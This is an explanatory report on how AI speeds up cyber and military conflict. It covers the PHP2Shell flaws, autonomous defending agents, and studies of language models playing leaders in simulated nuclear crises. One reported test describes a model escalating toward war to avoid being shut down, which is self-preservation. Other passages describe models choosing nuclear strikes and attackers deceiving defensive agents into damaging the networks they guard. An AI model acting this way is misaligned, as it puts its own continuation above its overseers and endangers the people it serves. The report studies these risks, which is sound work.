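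Shorter preparation would still give defenders less warning. Lohn mentions a suggestion that Russian hackers achieved little in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because they had too little time to prepare. If preparation took days, a network attack could accompany an invasion ordered at short notice, and defenders would have fewer chances to notice it coming. But governments already raise their alert levels mostly in response to political tension and troop movements, and those signs would remain because AI doesn't make troops move faster.

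AI can also multiply the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of getting in at least once, and 100 attempts give about 63%. To hold the risk at 10% over 100 attempts, the defender has to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a hundred copies of the same broken program would all fail together. Each failure may also show the defender where the attacker is working from.

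Lohn calls these assessments preliminary. They are based on a review of older arguments rather than experiments, and they date from April 2025, before the models that made finding flaws much cheaper.

### Machines that write fixes

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has held two contests for machines that find and repair flaws without human help. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems attacked and defended programs that DARPA had written for the contest and that ran on a simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last.

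The final of the second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, took place in August 2025 and was closer to real work. DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams' systems had to find them and write patches, which are code changes that remove flaws. A patch counted only if the program still worked afterwards. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11.

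Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that years of inspection have missed, though the 18 real flaws suggest that the systems' skill carries over. The contest also ended when the patch was written, before any company had to decide whether to trust it or any administrator had to restart a server.

Lohn points out that installing a patch usually takes much longer than writing it, because patches can require downtime or break other software. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded airlines. If developers take a week to write a patch and customers take 32 days to install it, cutting the writing to 45 minutes shortens the 39-day repair by only 18%. Lohn therefore expects a larger gain from AI that tests patches and predicts how they will affect a particular organisation's systems.

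People also have to judge the reports that AI helps to produce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who look after the core of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. One of them must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. If such a team receives ten times as many reports because of AI, its queue grows, and a serious flaw may wait behind dozens of harmless ones.

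### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

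Anthropic's restriction gave these organisations roughly two months to find the flaws, write patches and get them installed. If customers install patches at the pace Verizon measured in 2024, about half of the serious flaws would still be unpatched after two months, even if every patch had been ready on the first day. Organisations outside the programme benefited only when a participant repaired software they also used.

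Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws (turning them into working attacks), and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which is what the defenders in Project Glasswing need to do, was less clear. But a working attack can also help defenders, because it shows which of many suspected flaws needs fixing first.

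The seven-month figure also gives a rough idea of how long the advantage could last. If other developers stay on the trend, they should reach the April model's level around November. The head start was therefore probably longer than the two months before the June release, provided that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 worked and nobody stole the more capable model.

### October 2026: the PHP flaws

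Much of the delay in repairing a flaw can come before anyone writes a patch, as two flaws in PHP show. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, says it found one of them in 2024 but that work on a fix stalled for months. Decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists slowed the work. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) adds that the bugs researchers found in 2024 went unfixed because, although they looked worrying, nobody could exploit them.

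AI changed that assessment. The security firm Calif audited PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that the firm soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working demonstration. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the two flaws, which the press named PHP2Shell, could under the right conditions let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

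For months, the people who knew about the flaws kept them secret while they prepared patches. They planned to give the patches to the largest web hosts first and to everyone else on 21 October. On 12 October the project reserved identification numbers for the two flaws, according to *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) by GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to record attacks.

Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to a company statement reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned about the flaws. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

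The public warning came on 20 October. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes an announcement that set the release for 14:00 UTC the next day and reserved the right to publish earlier if details leaked. Details did leak, and Amazon found the first programs meant to demonstrate an attack at about 02:00 on 21 October. Over the next six hours, it recorded attempts that seemed to come from several groups. The PHP project brought the release forward after the flaws' identification numbers leaked, according to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026). This can't have gained much time, since the official entry for the first flaw appeared at 13:48, 12 minutes before the planned release.

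Without waiting for the patch, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and other sites went into maintenance mode. Administrators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The patch was out by then, but many of them were only starting the work needed to install it.

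Repair progressed very unevenly. DreamHost, a web host, had updated its entire network by 22 October. On the same day, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed one (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). About one service in 40 was therefore on a fixed version a day after the release. The true share of repaired services may have been higher, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number that scanners see. But many servers ran versions that were already out of date (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so their owners had probably skipped earlier updates too.

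### Why the wave of attacks stayed small

Mass attempts began soon after the release, but hardly any succeeded at first. By 26 October, decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to be easy targets. GreyNoise recorded its first successful attack on 28 October, almost a week after the release. By that evening it had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from the same address.

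There were also real victims. On 25 October, the research group Dream found traces of what appeared to be an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives the number as 24 firewalls and reports targets in four countries. Some reports of victims turned out to be wrong or premature. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks withdrew statements that had linked successful attacks to the flaws. The time from disclosure to first attack depends on what counts as an attack. An attempt came four days before the patches, an attack on an easy decoy succeeded within five days after them, and an attack on GreyNoise's sensors succeeded after nearly seven.

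Whittaker gives much of the credit to the months of secrecy, which let the largest hosts patch early. He says the secrecy largely held, whereas Barnes describes it as broken. Both can be right, since news of the flaws leaked, but a reliable way to exploit them did not. Luck also helped, because these flaws were hard to exploit.

An older defence may have mattered just as much. Specialists told Greig that attackers kept failing because operating systems shuffle where programs keep their data in memory. Engineers built that protection years ago against a whole class of flaws, without knowing about these two, so it needed no lead time to meet the timing condition. But it only delays attackers. One security company had found a way around it by 23 October, and another, Trail of Bits, reported but did not publish an attack program that worked on ordinary servers.

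Attackers had scanned the internet for unpatched servers, so they could have lists of targets ready when a reliable attack program appeared. An executive quoted by Greig expected defenders to have "days, not weeks" once that happened. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of them existed because the October repair was incomplete, so even administrators who had installed that patch within hours had to patch again.

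In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The low number of victims doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the early patches and the closed websites. With 41 million services exposed and a working attack in private hands, it was reasonable to spend a day on maintenance.

### Preparing alert levels in advance

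The websites that closed for a day were using a much quicker defence than a patch. Lohn argues that people can match the speed of AI if they plan ahead. They prepare several complete configurations of their network, each for a different level of alert, and automate the change between them. When trouble comes, a person only has to choose the level, and the change happens as fast as if an AI system had ordered it.

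Suppose a company needs ten minutes to notice an intruder and five to decide what to do. If it can then switch to a prepared configuration in ten seconds, it closes off its important machines after about 15 minutes, well before the average breakout time of 29 minutes. If its staff first have to work out which connections they can cut without stopping the payroll, they may need three hours. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which is too fast for either response. Against an intruder that fast, people can help only by raising the alert level before the attack or by letting software raise it.

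A prepared level works best when there is some warning, and the PHP announcement gave administrators most of a day. Those who knew which of their sites could go offline had time to take them down before the patch existed. For others, a software developer quoted by Tsai suggested changing two settings to lower the risk for a few hours, although one of PHP's own developers insisted that only the patch would solve the problem. An organisation could keep such changes ready for its most exposed software and test them in a quiet month to learn what they break.

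Defenders can also slow the attacker down. Many systems already lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Lohn suggests similarly pausing dangerous actions, such as deleting important files or sending out very large ones, until a person approves them. This lengthens the time to outcome, so slower safeguards can act before the damage is done. It also annoys honest users, who sometimes need to send large files in a hurry.

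Prepared levels can't adapt to a kind of attack that nobody foresaw, but an AI defender could. Staying on high alert is also expensive. A shop that takes its website offline at every rumour of an attack will lose more money to the shutdowns than to hackers, and its managers will soon stop listening to the security team. The plan therefore needs a rule for returning to normal as well as one for raising the alarm.

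### Letting the defending agent act alone

The alternative is to let an AI agent defend the network without asking anyone. This saves the minutes people take to decide, and against a breakout of 27 seconds it may be the only response fast enough. But Lohn considers some of the agent's options too risky to hand over. To stop an intruder, the agent might shut down a program, wipe a computer or switch off a service, and if it has misread the situation, it does the damage itself. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one defending agent locked itself out of its own machines.

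An attacker who deceives a defensive agent can make it harm the network it is meant to protect. For example, a hospital's agent that believes every computer is infected might switch off the whole network, without the attacker having to break into more than one machine. The risk grows if many organisations buy the same agent, because a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Suppliers could reduce this risk by making each copy behave a little differently.

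As in the flash war argument, fear of a faster opponent may push organisations to delegate to AI agents, and Lohn warns that an agent chosen for its speed may not be reliable enough. Mistakes would probably harm defenders more than attackers, because a defending agent has to keep a hospital or bank running, while an attacking agent that fails can often try again, although the failure may expose it.

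One compromise is to sort actions by how easily someone can undo them. The agent could disconnect a single computer from the network on its own, since a technician can reconnect it in minutes, but it would need a person's approval to wipe the machine. Disconnections would still need a limit, such as a maximum number of computers per hour. Otherwise an attacker who can fake alarms could get the agent to disconnect every computer in the building, even though each disconnection is harmless by itself.

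## Do AI models escalate more when time is short?

The flash war argument depends on AI systems answering force with more force. No war has tested this, but researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. In the most widely reported tournament, one of the three models became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline. It is less clear whether the deadline caused this, or whether a deadline in a game resembles time pressure in a war.

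### From human players to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research institute RAND, describes an early wargame on this subject. People played the states and imagined how their autonomous weapons would act, and the speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation. No AI system made the decisions, so the game is evidence of what experts expected from such machines.

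In 2024, Rivera and co-authors had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries, while another language model decided the result of each move. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed some escalation early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear steps. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model acting as referee can itself cause escalation, because its wording determines what happens in the game.

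Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. To investigate that instability, later researchers let models face each other over many turns, asked the same question repeatedly, and sometimes changed only one feature of the game.

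### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. Returning to the pre-crisis lines scored 0, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side with the more forceful action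 generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

The rules also included accidents. Any action at the nuclear level, even announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, a figure that made headlines. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the rate per action was much lower, at most 11% for even the most aggressive model. The per-game figure is higher because a game counts toward the 95% even if only one strike occurs in 20 turns.

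No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the pre-crisis lines, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may expect any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a model trying to win had little reason to concede. Under the scoring, a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on lost territory and got nothing in return, and in several scenarios the models were told that others would see backing down as weakness.

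The games provide some evidence for the feedback that the flash war argument depends on. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on its next turn only 25% of the time. But the pace varied widely depending on which models played. Two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

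### Nine games without a deadline, twelve with one

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Open-ended (9 games) | Deadline (12 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in turns | 21.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
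| GPT-5.2: mean score of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: mean score of its actions | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: mean score of its actions | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2: games won | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won | 100% | 33% |

Under a deadline, GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening to destroy cities. The other two models hardly changed, so the tournament doesn't support a general rule that AI models escalate more when time is short. Claude lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent.

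The shorter length of the deadline games is weak evidence of faster escalation. The longest deadline was 20 turns, so no deadline game could have lasted as long as the average open-ended one. About half of the gap in mean length comes from two open-ended games that ran to the 40-turn limit. The other seven open-ended games lasted about 16 turns on average. The deadlines can't explain the whole gap, though, because half of the 12 deadline games ended more than two turns before their deadline.

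Payne acknowledges a more serious problem. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline game, the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike and the instructions said that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government, and the models read that "all options must be considered". The models may have been responding to these hints rather than to the deadlines.

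GPT-5.2's results suggest that the scenarios' stories affected how far it escalated. A race for mineral deposits and the first-strike crisis both had a deadline of 15 turns. GPT-5.2 played each twice, and its escalation peaked at 450 and 725 in the mineral race but at 950 and 1,000 in the first-strike crisis. The difference must come from something else in the scenarios or from chance, which is possible with only two games of each. The shortest deadline also didn't produce the highest peaks.

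But the story doesn't fully explain the escalation either. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the first-strike story without an enforced deadline and chose to de-escalate. This is the study's closest thing to a proper comparison, although Payne gives no numbers for it. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both games of the mineral race, which had the least alarming story of the four. A deadline probably did make GPT-5.2 more willing to escalate, but nobody can work out from these games by how much.

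Accidents also inflated the figures. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised its chosen actions, 950 and 725, to 1,000. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, according to the LessWrong post, and one criticism in the post is that accidents could only make an action more extreme. The two that caused nuclear war also ended their games immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain or apologise.

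The contrast remains after correcting for those two accidents. Replacing the two scores of 1,000 with the levels GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the median peak of its eight deadline games from 900 to about 790, still more than four times the figure for open-ended games. Other accidents may have raised some of the remaining scores, but they could have happened in open-ended games too.

### A last turn is different from a rush

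GPT-5.2's explanation for its choice in the final turn of one mineral race was that it was behind, there was "no future turn to recover", and the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". These reasons are about having no more turns, not about having less time to think. The model had as long to think on turn 15 as on turn 1.

Game theorists have a standard argument, called backward induction, for why a known ending encourages attack. In the last round, neither side has a future relationship to protect, so each does best by attacking. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

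*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect without a nuclear scenario. In each round, two copies of a model each chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A copy did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, and worst if the reverse happened. Every game had at most ten rounds, but the models were told this in only some games. All 80 games in which they were told the limit ended in war, compared with 65% of the 80 games in which they were not.

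Knowledge of the ending was the only difference, so this is much better evidence than Payne's comparison. But wars also started later when the ending was known, after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds, while nearly every war with an unknown ending began in the first round. So a deadline can make war more likely without making it start sooner. Chupilkin also found that war became less common, at 42.5%, when the two sides could exchange messages and did not know when the game would end. It rose to 81.3% with three players and no messages.

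Real crises can have something like a last turn. A government that expects to lose its missiles within the hour may see its next decision as the final one that counts, and the results of both studies are a reason for concern in that situation. They are much less informative about a flash war, where there is too little time to think or check a signal, because neither Payne nor Chupilkin limited how long a model could reason before it moved.

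### One model in three tests

Two other studies also tested GPT-5.2, and the comparison shows how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the test.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent without them. The first nine rounds, in which tension rose, were already fixed, and the model made a single decision in the tenth and last. A launch would win the game with no possible retaliation. The instructions presented the scenario as an academic game, said that the leadership expected to win and never mentioned civilians.

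GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, including those in which its side was far ahead and would have won anyway. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war, which Payne took as a sign that its training had left a real limit. The launches in the English runs weaken that interpretation. Opponents in the tournament could strike back, so the risk of retaliation may have held the model back, rather than a trained reluctance to destroy a country. The board-game framing may also have made a launch seem harmless.

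Other models were less consistent. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. A separate experiment used the same situation but told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which had nothing to do with strategy or time, therefore raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. That increase was about as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to a crisis.

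In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a far larger set of questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

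Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. Threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. A single game between two such models could easily have gone another way, which weakens conclusions drawn from a tournament of 21 games.

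Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. These sentences raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points when the strike mentioned was strategic. The rate varied more with the country being advised, averaging 31% across all models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. None of the added sentences was about time, so the benchmark cannot show whether deadlines matter.

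Repeated decisions explain only a small part of the gap between these results and the tournament's. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision has about a 20% chance of using them at least once in 11 independent decisions, but GPT-5.2 used them in all eight of its deadline games. The rules, the opponent and the story must account for most of the rest.

### The goal may matter more than the clock

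A small experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) suggests that escalation can come from the goal a model is given. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players could write any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

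Each version was run only a few times, and the article does not name the models. Payne's design differed by giving the models a way to win and a fixed list of moves. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goal and the type of move. If half of those runs also had a deadline, the experiment could separate the effect of time from that of the story, which Payne's tournament could not do.

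Another explanation lies in the books and articles that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements may treat them as sincere. This could explain why no model made a concession, but it doesn't explain why the same model was peaceful in one game and ruthless in the next.

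Panda and Reddie add that games between language models provide data about language models, not about wars that people run. This objection is weaker for a conflict between AI systems, because there the models' behaviour is what matters. However, a military would give its system particular instructions, tools and limits, and each of them could change the result as much as the language did in Touchent's experiment.

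Newer versions have already replaced all three models in Payne's tournament. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November 2026, covers more recent ones, including Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. Fitoussi asked five models to handle a minor naval incident, and all of them chose a diplomatic protest every time. Fitoussi then added that parliament would shut the AI down that night and replace it with human diplomats if it de-escalated again. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now escalated in 299 of 300 runs, although this raised the risk of war to 10%. The other four almost always stayed with the protest.

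This threat had a time limit, but Grok's written reasoning was mostly about staying in command. The experiment therefore provides evidence about self-preservation but little about the effect of time pressure. It also suggests that large differences between models persist in the newer generation. A military that chose a model for its speed, without testing it in the kind of crisis it might face, would not know how readily it would escalate.

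### Why turns cannot be converted into hours

A turn in Payne's deadline games has no fixed length, so multiplying their 11.1 turns by the time a machine needs for a move would not give the length of an AI war. In the first-strike crisis, the enemy might attack "within hours", and the models had up to 15 turns. The text of another scenario mentioned each "day of inaction". Within a single game, a diplomatic protest and a full-scale assault by a whole army each took one turn.

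Models also treat a limit on turns differently from a limit on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job contract. With a limit of five to nine turns, they reached a deal in 98 to 100% of cases. With a limit of four to six minutes, announced once at the start, they reached one in 4%. The models had no clock, and the simulation deducted the time it would take to speak each message aloud. When the researchers showed them the remaining time at every turn, they reached a deal in 32% of cases.

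This result comes from a job negotiation, not a war, but it is a reason for caution about applying Payne's deadline effect to real time. A model that escalates on its last turn might not notice when a deadline set in minutes is about to pass. It might also let a ceasefire offer expire while still negotiating the terms. Giving the model a countdown would help it notice both deadlines, but could also bring back the last-minute escalation that Payne observed.

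Designers could time a game in hours by giving every move a realistic duration, such as a missile's flight time or the time it takes to replace a fleet of drones. The models' choices would then determine which moves occurred and how often, but the length of the war would depend largely on the durations the designers entered. Those durations have to come from evidence about weapons, factories and supply lines.

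## Does preparation on both sides make a conflict last longer?

A surprise attack can decide a war in a single morning if it catches the other side's weapons unprotected. When both sides are prepared, the first attack usually destroys less and the fighting lasts longer. The extra time raises T in the timing condition, so slower safeguards can be in place before the outcome is decided. The evidence that preparation prolongs fighting is a simple model from 1914 and several wars in which people made most of the decisions.

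### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester imagined a battle in which every machine can fire at any enemy machine. Suppose fleets of *A* and *B* drones meet, and each surviving drone destroys *k* enemy drones per hour on average. The fleets then shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies remain, so the larger fleet's advantage grows as the battle goes on. The quantity A² − B² stays constant throughout, which gives the square law its name. If B is the smaller fleet, it loses its last drone after

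t = (1/k) × artanh(B₀/A₀)

hours, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, grows without limit as the ratio of the two fleets approaches 1.

| Weaker side's starting strength, compared with the stronger | Hours until its last drone is gone, k = 0.1 | Hours, k = 0.05 | Share of the stronger fleet left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.0 | 87% |
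| 90% | 14.7 | 29.4 | 44% |
| 99% | 26.5 | 52.9 | 14% |

In the model, preparation makes a conflict last longer in two ways. Armour and decoys lower the kill rate, and halving that rate doubles every time in the table. Protection against an opening strike raises the defender's starting strength. Suppose two fleets are equal until a surprise attack destroys half of one of them on the ground. The surviving half lasts 5.5 hours. If the attack destroys only a tenth, the defender lasts 14.7 hours, or 29.4 hours if armour on both sides also halves the kill rate. The attacker wins in every case, but it keeps only 44% of its drones when the surprise attack destroys a tenth of the defender's fleet, compared with 87% when it destroys half.

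Lanchester's model leaves out most of what slows or ends real battles. Its machines find their targets instantly, never run out of ammunition and are not replaced when lost. They don't retreat or surrender, though real forces usually stop fighting long before they lose their last machine. The model also leaves out luck, which would often decide the winner between two nearly equal fleets.

In the model the larger fleet always wins, so the outcome is decided in the first minute. The hours in the table measure how long the losing side holds out. The extra time is useful only because something outside the model, such as reinforcements or a ceasefire, may arrive before that side is defeated.

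### What a first strike is worth

A side gains most from striking first when the enemy's weapons are easy to find and easy to destroy. Suppose a country keeps 200 aircraft on ten bases, and its enemy has 100 missiles that each have an 80% chance of destroying their target. The enemy can send ten missiles to each base and may destroy nearly everything there. If the country instead spreads its aircraft across 200 sites, the same missiles destroy 80 aircraft on average. If it also builds concrete shelters that cut each missile's chance of success to 20%, it loses about 20 aircraft and keeps 180. If the enemy has 200 aircraft, the country then starts the battle with 90% as many.

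Dispersal is expensive, because 200 sites need far more fuel trucks and mechanics than ten bases do. It also works better against missiles than against hackers. If all 200 aircraft run the same software, a single flaw may ground them all, however far apart they are. Reserves, which a country keeps out of the enemy's reach, can replace what the first strike destroys, but only if the forces at the front survive until the reserves arrive.

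A country has secure retaliation when enough of its weapons will survive any first strike to do the attacker unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines are the standard example of such weapons. The attacker would lose too much even if it won the war that followed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. If waiting costs nothing, attacking pays only when the prize is worth more than

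V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If an attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the enemy retaliates, a 90% chance of disarming the enemy justifies an attack only when the prize is worth at least about 12 units. At a 50% chance the prize has to be worth 102, and at 10%, 910. Submarines that an attacker can't find make disarming less likely, so they greatly increase the prize needed to justify an attack.

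The formula applies when a side that waits is safe. Suppose instead that the attacker expects to lose 50 by waiting, because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. At a 50% chance of success, the prize then has to be worth only 2 instead of 102. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. To be safe, a country therefore has to protect its forces and show the other side that it cannot carry out a disarming strike.

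Protection can look threatening. A missile shield that stops every incoming warhead protects its owner's cities, but it also takes away the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side may prefer to attack before the shield is finished. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* uses political scientist James Fearon's theory of war to describe this as a commitment problem. Both countries might do better if the weaker one paid the stronger one never to use its new weapon, but nobody can enforce that promise once the weapon exists.

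### The same enemies in 1967 and 1973

On 5 June 1967, after three weeks of crisis, Israel attacked Egypt's airfields with almost its entire air force, keeping only about a dozen fighters at home. The pilots arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. Egypt's aircraft were parked in the open, and by about midday Egypt had lost nearly 300 of its roughly 420 combat aircraft. Israel lost 19 aircraft that day. Without air cover, the Egyptian army in the Sinai desert soon collapsed. The war also drew in Jordan and Syria and ended on 10 June, but the first morning probably decided it.

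Egypt had warning, since it had moved its army into Sinai in May and both sides were openly preparing to fight. But Egypt had no shelters for its aircraft, and it couldn't have built them in three weeks.

Over the next six years Egypt built concrete shelters and, with Soviet help, a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles near the Suez Canal. On 6 October 1973 it attacked across the canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. This time Israel was unprepared. Its leaders learned only that morning that war would begin that day, and most of its soldiers were reservists who were still at home. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the war, many of them to the new missiles in the first few days.

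Israel survived the surprise because its reservists began to reach the fronts within a day or two, before the attackers could exploit their success. The United States and the Soviet Union flew replacement weapons to their allies. The fighting lasted until about 25 October, roughly three times as long as in 1967.

The 1967 and 1973 wars are the most useful comparison, since largely the same countries fought over the same ground. In 1967 Israel's surprise attack destroyed the forces Egypt needed in order to recover. The surprise attack on Israel in 1973 didn't destroy the forces Israel needed, and Egypt's air force was much safer from a counterattack than in 1967. Other things changed besides preparation, since Egypt wanted a limited gain in 1973 and the superpowers did more to supply both sides and to stop the fighting.

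### Weapons hidden close to the target

Attackers prepare too. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations had taken about 18 months. Ukraine's security service said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten of those. People piloted the drones remotely, and Ukraine said software took over in some that lost their signal.

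The trucks had carried the drones much of the way before the attack began, so the drones needed only a short flight and the bases had almost no warning. Russia had been at war for more than three years and had strong air defences, but many of its bombers stood in the open, as Egypt's aircraft had in 1967. Still, the attack had little effect on how long the war lasted. Russia had other bombers, as well as missiles and drones that didn't need bombers, and it kept striking Ukrainian cities.

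Twelve days later, on 13 June, Israel opened a war against Iran in a similar way. Its agents attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones and other weapons they had smuggled into Iran, while about 200 aircraft attacked from outside. The first strikes killed several of Iran's most senior commanders. Iran still fired missiles at Israel that evening, and had fired more than 500 by the time of a ceasefire on 24 June. About 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

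Israel gained control of the air within days, a success comparable to 1967, but Iran could retaliate without an air force. It had missiles in tunnels and on mobile launchers, and officers who could replace commanders who were killed. A first strike has to destroy whatever the enemy needs to keep fighting, which may not be what is easiest to hit.

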